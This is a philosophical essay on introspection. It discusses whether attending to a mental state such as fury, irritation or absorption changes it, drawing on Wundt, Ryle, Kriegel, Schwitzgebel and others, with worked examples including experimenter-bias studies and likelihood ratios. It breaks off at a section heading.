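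Wundt also warned that memory can add things that weren't part of the original experience. When Ruth recalls this afternoon's quarrel with her sister, she may include a pang of humiliation that came from their quarrel last Christmas, and may not notice that she has added it.

Brentano's law creates a further difficulty. Ruth's recollection of the quarrel is itself a current mental state, and she has to attend to it to describe it. If attention alters every mental state, it alters her recollection too. A defender of retrospection might reply that she is using the recollection as a record, like a photograph, and that altering a record doesn't change the events it recorded. That's fair, but attention may obscure part of the recollection, and Ruth has no other copy to check it against.

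Whether retrospection is worthwhile despite these drawbacks depends on the state. Waiting works better for fury than for the irritation on the telephone. Attending to the irritation at the time may weaken it, but if you wait until the evening, you may remember being asked repeatedly for your account number and not how the irritation felt. For a slight feeling, a small disturbance at the time may distort your account less than a long delay would.

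The defenders of retrospection knew that delay was a problem and wanted to keep it as short as possible. But in a laboratory, a short delay requires preparation. The observer has to know that the question is coming and still refrain from introspecting the experience until it is over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is arguably difficult.

A restaurant critic has the same trouble. Even if she writes nothing until she gets home, she tastes the soup knowing she will have to describe it. She probably eats it more slowly than other diners and enjoys it less, or perhaps more. Her review may therefore be accurate about her own dinner but give a wrong idea of theirs.

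Wundt warned in 1897 that the intention to observe a mental state can change it, and Hume had raised much the same worry about premeditation. Retrospection prevents the later act of observing from changing the state. But an observer who plans to look back has the intention to observe from the start, and that intention can still change the state.

Even a man with no such plan and an excellent memory may face Ryle's question of whether a twinge was compassion or guilt. Suppose he felt it when he passed a former colleague who had lost his job. If he misclassifies it, interference didn't cause the mistake, and he could have made the same one at the time. Hindsight may even help him. If he notices that he has avoided the colleague's street all week, he has some reason to call the twinge guilt. But a friend who had noticed his new route to work could have reached the same conclusion.

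### Sampling experience with a beeper

Later psychologists found a way to have people look back promptly without preparing for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Russell Hurlburt and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave people beepers to wear in their ordinary lives. The beeper went off only at long intervals and took the wearer by surprise. The wearer then had to say what had been going on in their mind just before the beep.

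This deals with the critic's problem quite well. Someone choosing tomatoes in a supermarket isn't choosing them in order to report on it, because they don't know the beeper is about to sound. The delay is also short, at least between the experience and the first look back at it. The method takes experiences as they turn up in ordinary life, much as Hume wanted to do with other people's behaviour. Asking people to think aloud would shorten the delay even more, but reporting while they think might change the thinking.

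The beeper can't entirely remove the prior intention, because people know they are wearing it and have agreed to report on their experiences. An unexpected beep keeps them from preparing for a particular moment, but they may still be somewhat more alert to their own minds than usual throughout the day. Long intervals between beeps probably help by giving people time to forget about the beeper.

The beep may also startle or annoy the wearer, who then has to separate those feelings from whatever came just before. A wearer who reports feeling tense may be describing the effect of the beep. Even a correct report takes much longer to write than the moment it describes, so the wearer has to remember that moment until they finish.

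The method doesn't help the man with the twinge. A beep might come within a second of the feeling, but he would still have to decide whether to write down "compassion" or "guilt". Deciding so soon may even be harder, because he hasn't yet spent a week avoiding the colleague's street.

Random sampling is also bad at catching rare states. Suppose Ruth is furious for ten minutes a month, is awake for sixteen hours a day, and wears a beeper that sounds at six random times a day while she is awake. In a thirty-day month she is awake for 28,800 minutes, so each beep has a 1 in 2,880 chance of finding her furious. With 180 beeps a month, one would catch her furious about once every sixteen months on average, and she would have to interrupt what she was doing to answer it.

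## Must an observation leave its object unchanged?

Mill, James and the psychologists who used beepers all tried to keep observing from changing the state they wanted to study. They saw the change as a nuisance. The non-intervention demand is much stricter, because it implies that someone who influences a mental state while examining it has not observed it at all.

Ryle did not state that an observation must leave its object unchanged, but Wundt came close to saying so in *Outlines of Psychology* (1897). He defined observation "in its proper sense" as investigating things without interfering with them. He thought that even intending to observe a mental process alters it, so he concluded that nobody can purely observe an individual mind. He held that this would be possible only if minds contained lasting objects that, like minerals, stayed the same whether or not anyone attended to them.

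Wundt could have argued from this against studying the mind by observation, but he concluded instead that psychologists should experiment. He defined an experiment as observation combined with deliberate interference, and he thought scientists should prefer it wherever possible. A botanist can usually leave a plant alone because it lasts, but a physicist studying an electric discharge has to set it off at a chosen moment and vary the conditions. Mental processes are more like the discharge, so Wundt wanted psychologists to cause a sensation of a tone by sounding one, then change the tone and find out what difference it made. He called this "experimental observation".

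The objection uses "observation" in two senses. In the strict sense, an observation must by definition leave its object unchanged, but this is only a weak objection to introspection, because a chemist who heats a compound isn't observing it in that sense either and still learns about it. In the wider sense, which includes experiments, the demand that the object stay unchanged is false. To use the demand against introspection, a critic needs a sense of "observation" in which the demand is true and failing to meet it matters.

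Wundt could point out that the chemist chooses how much heat to apply and can measure it, whereas nobody chooses or measures the effect of intending to observe. This difference is real and gives us a reason to distrust interference of unknown size, but it doesn't justify the demand that there be no interference at all.

Comte also wanted observation to leave the mind unchanged. In a passage quoted in *Mill and Mental Phenomena*, he complained that the action of a mind observing itself "cannot be pure and natural". He argued that you have to pause your thinking to observe it, which leaves nothing to observe. Mill replied that "a difficulty is not an impossibility". Someone adding up a column of figures may slow down slightly when she notices which row she has reached. Noticing has then changed her thinking a little, but it hasn't stopped her from adding.

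### Tyre gauges and soup

When you press a gauge onto the valve of a bicycle tyre, a little air escapes. Suppose the pressure was 60.5 pounds per square inch beforehand and the gauge shows 60. You know what the pressure is now and that it was slightly higher before. Yet if an observation must leave its object unchanged, you have not observed the pressure in the tyre. Similarly, a cook learns whether the soup needs salt by tasting it, even though this leaves less soup in the pot.

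Some observations use up their object. The surest way to find out whether a match will light is to strike it, which shows that the match was good but leaves it spent.

A cook who opens the oven to check on a soufflé may make it sink. If it sinks slowly, she has time to see how high it had risen. If it collapses the instant she opens the door, she can't tell whether it had ever risen. Ryle's cool scientist is in much the same position, but the person on the telephone whose irritation drops a little is more like someone using a tyre gauge, which lets out a little air but still gives a useful reading.

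A defender of the demand could say that it forbids only large changes. But a change too large for one purpose may not matter for another. If you only want to know whether the tyre is flat, you can lose much more air than if you are preparing for a race. The demand would then be advice about particular observations.

The demand may also seem plausible because people confuse it with a better rule, that an observer must not produce the thing they claim to find. If a doctor asks whether your scalp itches and her question makes it start itching, you have not discovered an existing itch. But if it was already itching and her question made it slightly worse, you are reporting an itch you had before she spoke.

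### Does perception leave things alone?

Introspection might have to leave its object unchanged if it were a kind of perception and perception always left its objects unchanged. In *A New Perceptual Theory of Introspection*, the philosopher Uriah Kriegel argues that introspection is a kind of perception. He answers three objections to this view, none of which is that introspection alters its object. But his method is useful here because he separates what is essential to perception from what is true of only some kinds of it.

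Charles Siewert objects that introspection never presents anything as staying the same while its appearance changes. In vision, when a cloud passes over a poppy, the poppy looks darker, but the flower itself does not look as if it has changed. Kriegel replies that smell doesn't seem to present things this way either, and smelling something is still a way of perceiving it.

The same test counts against the non-intervention demand. Looking at a strawberry has practically no effect on it, but tasting it involves breaking it up in your mouth. If you squeeze a peach to find out whether it is ripe, you may bruise it. Sight and hearing usually leave their objects unchanged, but taste and touch are also kinds of perception, so leaving the object unchanged can't be essential to perception.

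According to Kriegel, perceptual experience essentially makes us directly aware of something and presents it as existing here and now. He thinks introspection is similar, except that it presents its object as occurring now in oneself. He borrows the example of a man who thinks he is happy doing the dishes when he resents it. The man would still be wrong if he had been happy doing them a month earlier, because his judgement is about the present. So if your irritation drops when you attend to it, and you judge that you are slightly irritated, you may be right about how irritated you are now.

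Denis Arnold, in *Introspection and its objects* (1997), also defended the traditional view that the mind can examine some of its own states while they are happening. He argued that critics of this view had not properly distinguished the things a person might introspect, and that at least two cognitive states are genuine objects of introspection. His argument is a good reason to be suspicious of any rule that treats all mental states alike. You can probably ask yourself whether you believe the chemist's closes at six without changing the belief, even if you can't examine a fit of laughter without changing it.

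Bitbol and Petitmengin object to the idea of disturbance itself. They argue that it makes sense to say introspection disturbs an experience only if we have some other way of knowing what the undisturbed experience is like. They compare introspection with quantum mechanics, where physicists at first said that measuring instruments disturb the things they measure. Niels Bohr later dropped this claim and held that the experimental conditions help to define what the physicist observes. Bitbol and Petitmengin suggest treating introspective reports similarly, as reports about experience as it is when someone reflects on it.

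This would satisfy the demand too easily. Ruth wants to know how furious she was with her sister, and learning only what her fury was like once she reflected on it doesn't help her much. We also have some independent evidence about undisturbed states. If Ruth stops shouting whenever she starts to examine her feelings, her sister can hear the difference. But this evidence is rough, and we may have almost none for states that show little in behavior. That makes the demand hard to apply, because a person who followed it often couldn't tell whether she had observed anything.

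The demand also suggests that a mental state occurs first and introspection then registers it. In *An integrative view on consciousness and introspection* (2017), Overgaard and Mogensen ask whether the two are related in this serial way or affect each other. They describe the direct evidence as sparse, but think it points to something more complicated than a simple sequence.

### Bright rats and slow walkers

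Experimenter bias, the influence of an investigator's expectations or conduct on the results the investigator records, suggests an argument against the non-intervention demand. If an experimenter influences a human or animal subject, we have reason to distrust the result, but we don't conclude that no experiment took place. Similarly, if a person influences her own irritation by attending to it, we may have reason to distrust her report, but we shouldn't conclude that she did not introspect.

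In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode published *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*. They gave each of twelve students five rats to train in a T-shaped maze, where the rats had to learn to run to the darker arm. Six students believed that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes, and the other six believed that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. In fact they were all ordinary laboratory rats, which Rosenthal and Fode had labeled at random.

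The supposedly bright rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day, about 50% more than the 1.54 averaged by the supposedly dull ones. The supposedly dull rats refused to leave the starting point on 29% of trials, compared with 11% for the others. The students with supposedly bright rats also said they had handled them more gently, which may help explain the difference.

If the students counted correctly, their records of the experiment were accurate about their own rats, but we can't conclude from these figures that bright rats inherit their talent.

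The students may have miscounted, since one who expected success might have given a hesitant rat the benefit of the doubt. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues largely avoided this problem in *Behavioral Priming* (2012) by timing people with infrared sensors. They were trying to repeat a well-known experiment in which people walked more slowly down a corridor after working on sentences containing words associated with old age. In their first experiment, with 120 participants, the words had no effect on walking speed.

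For a second experiment, with 50 participants, the researchers recruited ten experimenters and led half of them to expect that people exposed to the words would walk more slowly, and the other half to expect the opposite. This time the people who had seen the words walked more slowly, but only when the experimenter expected them to.

Expectations could not bias the sensors, so the slow walking was probably real. The experimenters had apparently influenced the participants without knowing it. A scientist could read the sensors correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about how the words affect people. Similarly, in introspection, Ruth may report accurately that she feels calm but be wrong to infer that she was calm before she asked herself.

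These experiments only partly support the analogy. Both teams could detect the bias because they gave different experimenters different expectations and compared the results. If every student had believed that their rats were bright, the students' records would not have shown the effect of that belief.

### Ryle's examiner

Ryle often treated the difficulty of knowing one's own mind as a problem of bias, so he took the introspective psychologists' accusations against each other seriously. In their dispute over whether people can think without images, Titchener's laboratory at Cornell reported images or other sensory elements in every thought, while psychologists at Würzburg reported thoughts without any.

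According to Bitbol and Petitmengin, later study of the texts suggests that the observers agreed more than their professors did. People in both laboratories described vague, elusive processes that seemed to carry the whole meaning of a situation, but the two schools interpreted these descriptions differently. If this is right, theory influenced how the psychologists interpreted the reports more than what the observers noticed, and the dispute is weaker evidence against introspection than Ryle supposed. But the observers' agreement doesn't prove their descriptions correct, because both groups may have had the same preconceptions about thinking.

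Bias also explains why the lazy pupil finds it hard to judge himself impartially. Ryle compared him to an examiner who is also sitting the exam and so can't see clearly how the candidate behaves under questioning, but Ryle did not say that no examination takes place.

Ryle also noticed that a test can change what it is meant to measure if the subject recognises it. If you know someone is testing you for conceit, your conceit may lead you to act humbly, and if you are modest you may try to act conceited. So he thought we can't find out about someone's motives by setting tests they will recognise. Tests of ability are different, because wanting to impress his teacher won't enable a boy to do long division, even if he knows she is testing him.

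His solution was to rely on ordinary observation. An observer can usually recognise conceit from a few incidents of someone boasting, sneering at others or getting bored when the conversation turns against them. But he made an exception for cases where "the candidate and the examiner happen to be identical", because a conceited man who sets himself a test of conceit will always recognise the test.

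### An observer nobody can replace

That exception points to the best objection to the analogy. If an experimenter's expectations are influencing the rats, a colleague can keep her from knowing which rats are supposed to be bright, or put someone else in charge of the maze. Nobody else can introspect Ruth's irritation, and she can't introspect it without knowing that she is the one being studied. Her influence on her own irritation may therefore be built into the method.

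The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because an introspector can know that she is introspecting without knowing the theory under test. Psychologists could also copy Doyen's design by leading half of a group to expect that an itch gets stronger when they attend to it, and the other half to expect that it fades. If the two halves gave different reports, their expectations would be a likely cause. But this comparison would miss any effect that attention has regardless of what people expect. It also wouldn't show whether the expectations had changed the itches or only what people were willing to report.

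Replacing the observer is also harder in ordinary science than the objection assumes. A rat runs a maze for the first time only once, so a second experimenter can't watch the same run and has to train another rat under similar conditions. Psychologists can likewise play the same tone for another listener. But some mental states, such as those in a quarrel about a dead mother's piano, are difficult to repeat even roughly.

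Researchers can sometimes replace introspection with a different instrument. Kriegel (2013), in *A hesitant defense of introspection*, gives the example of Roger Shepard's work on mental imagery. When people compare two similar shapes turned at different angles, it seems to them that they rotate one in their minds. Shepard found that people took longer to judge that the shapes were alike when the angle between them was greater. This is what you would expect if they were rotating an image, and nobody had to trust an introspective report to record the times.

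Other reports are much harder to check. Kriegel spelled "elephant" in his head and reported that the letters were small capitals in pinkish white. He lists evidence that someone else might use to find this out, such as a brain scan, a poster on the wall or a drawing in pink crayon. He admits that he could be wrong about the colour. But if there is no such evidence, other people have only his testimony and cannot correct it.

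The objection shows that bias in introspection is often harder to detect than bias in a laboratory. It does not rescue the non-intervention demand, because an observation that nobody can check may still be an observation. A sceptic might reply that if we can't rule out bias in any particular report, we have no right to trust any of them. Ryle answered a similar worry about hypocrisy. Anyone might be pretending to be sorry on a given occasion, but it doesn't follow that everyone might always be pretending. We understand pretence because we know what real contrition is like, and we know how to expose a pretender, for example by asking him to give up half his fortune. Ryle's answer is less reassuring about the colour of imagined letters, because it is hard to think of a comparable test for that.

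### A weaker requirement

We could ask whether a person is more likely to be in a mental state when she reports it, instead of demanding that introspection have no influence on that state. Kriegel proposes a minimal standard of this kind. A person must be more likely to be having an experience if she seems to find it in herself than if she doesn't, and more likely to seem to find it if she is having it than if she isn't. He compares this with smelling raspberries. Our noses are far from perfect, but raspberries are more likely to be nearby when we seem to smell them.

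An observer can meet this standard even if she often changes what she observes. Suppose Ruth is irritated during 40 of her next 100 telephone calls and checks her feelings once in every call. Checking ends the irritation in 10 of the 40 calls, which leaves 30 in which she is still irritated. She reports irritation in 27 of these, and wrongly reports it in 6 of the other 70 calls. So 27 of her 33 reports of irritation are right, or about 82%. In the 67 calls where she reports none, she is irritated in only 3, or about 4%. Her reports are very good evidence of how she feels when she makes them, even though checking ended the irritation in a quarter of the calls where she had it.

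Kriegel's standard is too weak to define observation. Ruth's reports would meet it even if she had never introspected and had just looked at her jaw in the hall mirror each time. The standard tests only whether her reports have any value as evidence, and reports that pass by a small margin would be weak evidence.

Kriegel thinks his standard should probably not apply to experiences he calls "elusive", which can exist only while the person is not attending to them introspectively. For example, a basketball player who is completely absorbed in the game may lose the feeling of absorption if she stops to examine it, leaving her nothing to introspect.

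## Which interference spoils a report, and which is harmless?

How much harm Ruth's checking did to her reports depends on whether they were meant to describe how she felt as she answered or how she had felt just before she checked. She checked her feelings during each of 100 telephone calls and denied being irritated in 67 of them. Of those denials, 3 were wrong about how she felt as she made them. But checking had ended her irritation in 10 calls. If she denied being irritated in all 10, then 13 of her 67 denials, about 19%, were wrong about how she had felt just before she checked.

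### Before, during or in general

Suppose your irritation is six on a ten-point scale and drops to four as soon as you attend to it. You would be right to say "I'm at about four" but wrong to say "I was at about four when you asked". You would also be wrong to conclude that people who have to repeat their account number usually get to about four, because most of them never attend to their irritation.

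A report can be about a mental state before the person observes it, the state while they observe it, or that kind of state in general. Which one matters depends on the report's purpose. A dentist deciding whether to give more anaesthetic needs to know how much the tooth hurts while the patient is attending to it, since the patient will hardly be thinking about anything else. A bank that wants to know how annoying its security questions are needs to know how annoyed callers feel when they aren't examining their annoyance.

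A general claim can be true even if every report behind it is wrong. Suppose a hundred callers all start with an irritation of six, and attending to it raises it by a point for half of them and lowers it by a point for the other half. Fifty callers then report seven and fifty report five. Nobody has reported their earlier state correctly, but the average is still six. If attending had lowered everyone's irritation by a point, the average would be wrong too, and asking more callers wouldn't help.

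In *Introspection, What?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that it would be unnatural to call a judgement introspective unless the person formed it with the aim of reflecting some sensitivity to the target state. If he is right, the speaker's aim helps to settle which state a report is about. But people often don't make their aim clear. "Yes, I'm annoyed" could describe how the speaker felt when asked or when answering, and in ordinary conversation it rarely matters which.

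Interference can matter in an experiment. *The empirical case against introspection* (Peels, 2016) discusses a study in which Anthony Marcel asked people with normal sight to blink, press a button or say "yes" when they felt that a light had come on. In one pair of later blocks of trials, they blinked on 78% of the trials with a light and 30% of those without one. They said "yes" on 58% and 40%, which is much less accurate. People therefore seem to be poor judges of their own experience, at least when they have to speak.

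Peels replies that the way people answer may affect whether they experience the light at all. Someone ready to blink might see a flicker that someone ready to speak would miss, and both could be reporting their experiences correctly. This is a good reply for answers given on different trials, but Marcel found that people often answered "yes" with their eyes and "no" with their hands on the same trial. To defend both answers, we would have to say that one person had and lacked the experience at the same time. Marcel himself thought that this line of reply casts doubt on there being a single subject who has the experiences and reports them. Peels also replies, more modestly, that the light was brief or faint, and that any perceptual judgement becomes unreliable if the task is hard enough.

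### What the change does to the answer

A change in the target state is harmless if it affects something the report doesn't mention. A patient may make the pain in her knee sharper by attending to it, but if the doctor only asked which knee hurts, her answer is no less accurate. Christopher Hill, in *Introspective Awareness of Sensations* (1988), compares attending to a sensation with turning up the volume on a radio. He thinks attention makes a pain more severe or an itch more insistent, and sometimes adds detail to the sensation. Even if he is right, a stronger itch is still an itch, so you may know that you have one while overestimating how strong it was before you attended to it.

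A coarse report is also hard to spoil. Bitbol and Petitmengin argue that measurements in the natural sciences are so reliable because observers have to sort what they see into coarse categories, such as whether a needle lies within a certain interval. "I'm irritated" is similarly coarse, since it stays true if the irritation drops from six to four. The report is at risk only if the irritation was so slight that a small drop could end it.

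Even a change in the feature you are reporting does no harm if you know how large it is. Put a thermometer that is at 20 °C into 200 grams of water at 60 °C. The water warms the thermometer and the thermometer cools the water until both are at the same temperature, which is the temperature you read. Warming this thermometer by one degree takes 10 joules, and warming the water by one degree takes 836 joules. If no heat escapes to the cup or the air, the reading is

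(836 × 60 + 10 × 20) ÷ (836 + 10) ≈ 59.5 °C.

The reading is half a degree below the water's original temperature. The thermometer has warmed by about 39.5 degrees, so it has taken about 395 joules from the water. That loss cools this much water by 395 ÷ 836, or about 0.5 degrees. Adding this to the reading gives the original 60 °C.

The correction would work even if the change were much larger. In 5 grams of water the same thermometer would show about 47 °C, which is 13 degrees too low, and the same calculation would still give you 60. An error of 2 degrees that you couldn't calculate would be worse, because you couldn't correct for it.

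Introspection is at a disadvantage here because nobody knows how much attending to irritation reduces it, and the amount probably varies between people and from day to day. Psychologists can estimate the average effect by comparing people who report on a state with people who don't, but correcting Ruth's report by that average might make it less accurate.

We often need only to rank pains by intensity. Suppose that attending to a pain halves it, so that pains of eight, six and two become four, three and one. A patient who compares her pain on two drugs will give numbers that are too low, but she will be right about which drug left her in more pain, and that may be all her doctor needs.

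A ranking of feelings by strength can go wrong if examining them weakens strong feelings more than mild ones. If Ruth's fury drops from nine to three when she examines it, while her irritation drops only from five to four, she will rank the irritation above the fury. This problem matters if Ryle chose his examples well, because he chose violent states. The ranking can also go wrong if she examines one feeling more closely than the other.

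Sometimes observing a mental state ends it. If you half wake and wonder whether you are asleep, the wondering may finish waking you. You can then truthfully say that you are awake, but that doesn't show whether you were asleep a few seconds ago. To find that out, you have to rely on evidence such as a dream you still remember or a part of the radio programme that you missed.

Introspection can also create a state, which is hard to distinguish from discovering one. Hill quotes Pillsbury's remark that if you attend to any point on your skin for a few moments, you will find itches or prickles there that you hadn't noticed. On what Hill calls the Inner Eye Hypothesis, those sensations were already there, and an internal scanner picked them up without changing them. On the Volume Control Hypothesis, which Hill prefers, attending to the spot turned unconscious information into a sensation, much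 as switching on a radio turns radio waves into sound. You would say "my elbow itches" in either case. If Hill is right, your elbow didn't itch until you attended to it, but your report still has some basis, because the information was there before the itch.

### How much does an answer tell you?

Observing a mental state may end it on some occasions and leave it unchanged on others, so it is useful to measure how informative a person's answer is. One measure is the likelihood ratio. For the answer "yes, I was angry", it is the proportion of angry people who say yes divided by the proportion of calm people who say yes. If the ratio is 1, the answer is not evidence either way. The further it rises above 1, the more a yes should increase your confidence that the person was angry. For the answer "no", the ratio is the proportion of angry people who say no divided by the proportion of calm people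 who say no, and an informative answer has a ratio well below 1.

Suppose somebody asks 1,000 people whether they are angry, and 200 of them were angry just before the question. Suppose also that looking inward doesn't change whether they are angry, and that 95% of the angry people and 5% of the calm people say yes. That gives 190 correct yeses and 40 incorrect ones, so someone who says yes has about an 83% chance of having been angry (190 in 230). Of the 770 people who say no, 10 were angry, or about 1%. The table compares this with two invented cases in which looking interferes.

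| Effect of looking | Angry people who say yes | Calm people who say yes | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance of anger after a yes | Chance of anger after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% | 1% |
| Often destroys anger | 70% | 5% | 14 | 78% | 7% |
| Often creates anger | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% | 2% |

If looking for anger often ends it, a yes is still good evidence of anger, because calm people are no more likely to say yes, although fewer angry people do. A no loses much more of its value as evidence, because 60 of the people who say no were angry a moment earlier, compared with 10 when looking has no effect.

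If looking for anger often creates it, a yes is weak evidence that someone was already angry, because 400 people who were calm before they looked now answer yes, along with 190 who were angry. A no is still informative, since anyone who looks and finds no anger probably had none to begin with.

The likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how many people were angry at the start, so you can use it in a different crowd. If 80% of the people in a complaints queue are angry, and looking for anger often creates it, a yes raises the chance that a person was already angry only from 80% to 88%.

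Destruction is the case closest to Ryle's. If Ruth examines herself in the middle of a quarrel and finds that she is furious, her sister should believe her. If she finds that she is calm, her sister has less reason to believe that she was calm all along. This holds only if some fury survives being examined. If looking always ended anger, angry and calm people would be equally calm by the time they answered, and 5% of each group would mistakenly say they were angry. The ratio would be 1, and you could learn nothing from either answer about how they had felt before.

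All these percentages are about anger before looking. In the case where looking often creates anger, suppose calm people say yes so often because half of them become angry when they look. Then 600 people are angry when they answer, and 570 of them say yes, as do 20 of the 400 who are still calm. About 97% of the 590 people who say yes are right about how they feel when they answer, although only 32% of them were angry before looking.

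### Better than chance

Ruth's telephone reports met the minimal standard that Kriegel calls "introspective minimalism", which is only that reports do better than chance. He states it as two conditions, which are equivalent: people are more likely to have an experience when they report it than when they don't, and more likely to report it when they have it than when they don't. Suppose that, across all occasions, a person has the experience and reports it *a* times, reports it without having it *b* times, has it without reporting it *c* times, and does neither *d* times. The first condition is then *a*/(*a* + *b*) > *c*/(*c* + *d*), and the second is *a*/(*a* + *c*) > *b*/(*b* + *d*). Both simplify to *ad* > *bc*, which is also the condition for the likelihood ratio of a yes to be greater than 1.

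So even the case where looking often creates anger passes easily, because 190 × 400 is much larger than 400 × 10, although two out of three people who said yes had not been angry. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener*, gives a more extreme example. Suppose that people who report an experience have a 4% chance of having it, and people who don't report it have a 2% chance. Introspective minimalism would be true, even though 96% of the reports of having the experience would be wrong.

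Kriegel could answer that he only wanted to show that introspection provides some evidence, and that weak evidence can add up. Five independent yeses with a ratio of 1.9 each have a combined ratio of about 25, which is better than a single yes without any interference. If you knew that a delayed train had annoyed either everyone in a carriage or no one, five weak reports would help you find out which, but they must be independent. If the same rude interviewer made all the passengers angry by questioning them, five yeses may be little better evidence than one.

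Peels asks for more than Kriegel does. He counts introspection as reliable only if it produces true beliefs in most cases, including cases slightly different from the actual ones. He doesn't say how often it must succeed. But getting most answers right isn't enough to make reports useful either. Where looking often creates anger, 590 of the 1,000 answers are right about the state before looking, yet you would be right 800 times if you ignored the answers and assumed that everybody had been calm. The answers are useful only if you treat yeses and noes differently, as you do when you use the likelihood ratio.

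### Does exempting absorption concede Ryle's point?

Kriegel applies his standard only to normal people in normal circumstances, and only to experiences that are not elusive. His examples of elusive experience include a basketball player's absorption in the game and experiences at the "fringe" of consciousness, such as the faint feeling of the soles of his shoes while he looks at his laptop. If he attended to that feeling, it would no longer be at the fringe.

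Kriegel also considers fury, because Schwitzgebel raised it as a counterexample. Fury consumes a person, and introspecting it seems to require some detachment. He first suggests that fury may be elusive too, and so exempt.

That would concede Ryle's conclusion about fury, but it would do little damage to Kriegel's position, because the argument covers only agitations. It would also concede more than Ryle claimed. If Ruth can attend to her fury and stay livid, her fury isn't elusive in Kriegel's sense, even though she can't examine it dispassionately.

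Kriegel has a better reply, which makes the exemption unnecessary. Even if furious people seldom introspect, they may still be more likely to find fury in themselves than people who aren't furious. If they do so on 2 occasions in 100, and other people on 1 occasion in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 20, so we have good reason to believe someone who does find fury. Failing to find it is almost no evidence that a person isn't furious.

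Kriegel also mentions that a furious person may introspect indirectly, by remembering the fury afterwards, though he admits that this may stretch the word "introspection" too far. Ryle proposed the same remedy, so here the two disagree mostly about what to call it.

The same distinction between present and past limits the exemption for absorption, because a person can't accurately report an elusive experience as present but can still report it accurately soon afterwards. If the player stops to examine her absorption and says "I'm completely absorbed", she is wrong. If she says "I was completely absorbed until you asked", she may be right, and she may know it partly because she felt the interruption.

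Schwitzgebel warns that Kriegel's exemptions "might do a lot of work", and he thinks the one for fringe experience is especially large. Some people believe they feel their feet in their shoes all day, while others believe they feel them only when they think about them. If fringe experiences are exempt, introspection may be unable to settle who is right, and we wouldn't know whether ordinary consciousness is crowded or nearly empty. A theory of consciousness can hardly avoid assuming one or the other. Exempting fringe experience might put most of the mind beyond the reach of introspection, which exempting fury would not do.

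The restriction to normal circumstances causes a similar problem. Philosophers disagree about whether a tilted coin looks elliptical in some sense. Schwitzgebel points out that each side could accept introspective minimalism and still dismiss the other as too biased to count as "normally circumstanced".

### How could anyone know which states are exempt?

You can't say that absorption disappears under examination without some idea of what it was like beforehand. Bitbol and Petitmengin make this point against the claim that introspection disturbs an experience, and they note that Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, answered the early critics of introspection the same way.

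The player can meet the demand fairly well, at least if memory counts as a way of knowing what the experience was like. After the match, she remembers thinking only about the game for long stretches, until somebody asked how she was feeling. Her coach can add some outside evidence. If her passing gets worse whenever he asks her to monitor her feelings, monitoring is disrupting something, although it may be her skill more than her experience.

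A fringe experience is by definition at the edge of attention, so you can't examine it *as* fringe once it is at the centre. This leaves open whether attending to the experience changes anything else about it, such as how the pressure of the shoe feels.

It would be a mistake to exempt every experience that people describe badly, because minimalism could then never fail: each failure would count as another elusive experience. People may also describe an experience badly even when examining it doesn't change it. Tim Bayne, in *Elusive phenomenology*, uses "elusive" for experiences that are hard to introspect for reasons other than attention, and his main example is visual imagery. When you report that you seem to see a red tomato, you are usually also ready to judge that there is a red tomato in front of you, and you can use one judgement to support the other. When you report that you are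 imagining a red tomato, you have no such judgement about the world to support your report. Bayne suggests that this may help explain why people's reports about imagery are so insecure.

Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by varying when people learn that they have to report. If attention is destroying the experience, people should describe it better when they are unexpectedly asked about it just after it ends than when they have been watching for it. If the problem is a lack of support, the surprise should help much less. Poor memory could hide the difference, so failing to find one wouldn't prove much.

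The existence of exempt states is a weak argument against introspection of other states. In *Motivating pessimism*, Bayne says that sceptics argue first that introspection does badly with certain kinds of experience, and then that it does badly in general. He finds the second step suspect because there are easy cases as well as hard ones. For example, someone who can't tell whether she felt her shoes all morning may still know that she has a toothache.

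There may be no test that works for the feeling of the shoes, though. Attending to your feet now tells you only what they feel like when you attend to them. A surprise question about the last few seconds relies on your memory of something you barely noticed, and Schwitzgebel doubts that memory is suited to settling the matter. If methods that don't use introspection also fail, he thinks we might have no way to find out whether we feel our shoes when we aren't attending to them.

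## Does attending to an experience change it?

When you turn your attention to your feet, the feeling of your shoes is no longer at the edge of your awareness. Giustina thinks every act of introspection makes this kind of difference. You have to attend to an experience to find out what it is like, but attending to it may change what it is like. She calls this the phenomenal modification problem ("phenomenal" refers to how an experience feels to the person having it). Brentano had the same worry about anger and gave up on inner observation, but Giustina thinks introspection can still work despite the problem.

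Giustina begins with attention to ordinary things. When you listen to a jazz band and start to follow the saxophone, its sound may become more definite, so that you can make out the pitch more exactly, and it may seem a little louder. It also moves into the foreground while the piano recedes. She thinks this change in how much each sound stands out happens whenever attention shifts, but that the sound becomes more definite or louder only sometimes.

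Giustina thinks that attending to your experience of hearing the saxophone has similar effects. If you are angry with a rude cashier and turn your attention to the anger, the anger stands out more and the cashier's rudeness less. She adds that pain tends to hurt more when you attend to it, that anger tends to weaken, and that some experiences of colour may stay just as intense.

She supports these claims about introspection mainly with examples. The best laboratory evidence concerns attention to things people can see, so its bearing on introspection depends on whether attending to an experience is a different activity from attending to its object.

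### Can you attend to an experience at all?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggested looking at a tree and trying to attend to your visual experience of it. He predicted that you would find only features of the tree. If he is right, attending to your experience of the saxophone is just listening to the saxophone, perhaps more carefully. Evidence about attention to objects would then apply directly to introspecting visual and auditory experience.

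Some philosophers reply that we can attend to the little lights we see when we press on our eyes, or to the blur when we look at a tree without our glasses. The blur doesn't seem to belong to the tree. Charles Siewert agrees that we don't withdraw our attention from the tree when we reflect on seeing it, but he thinks we can also give the experience a certain sort of attention. On his view, experiments on attention to objects cover only part of what happens in introspection.

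Harman's example also fits trees much better than anger. If you tried to examine your anger by attending more closely to the cashier, you would probably notice another smirk and get angrier. Giustina expects you to get less angry when you attend to the anger itself. If she is right, the two kinds of attention can have opposite effects on the same feeling, and evidence about one may mislead us about the other.

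### Two striped patches and a black dot

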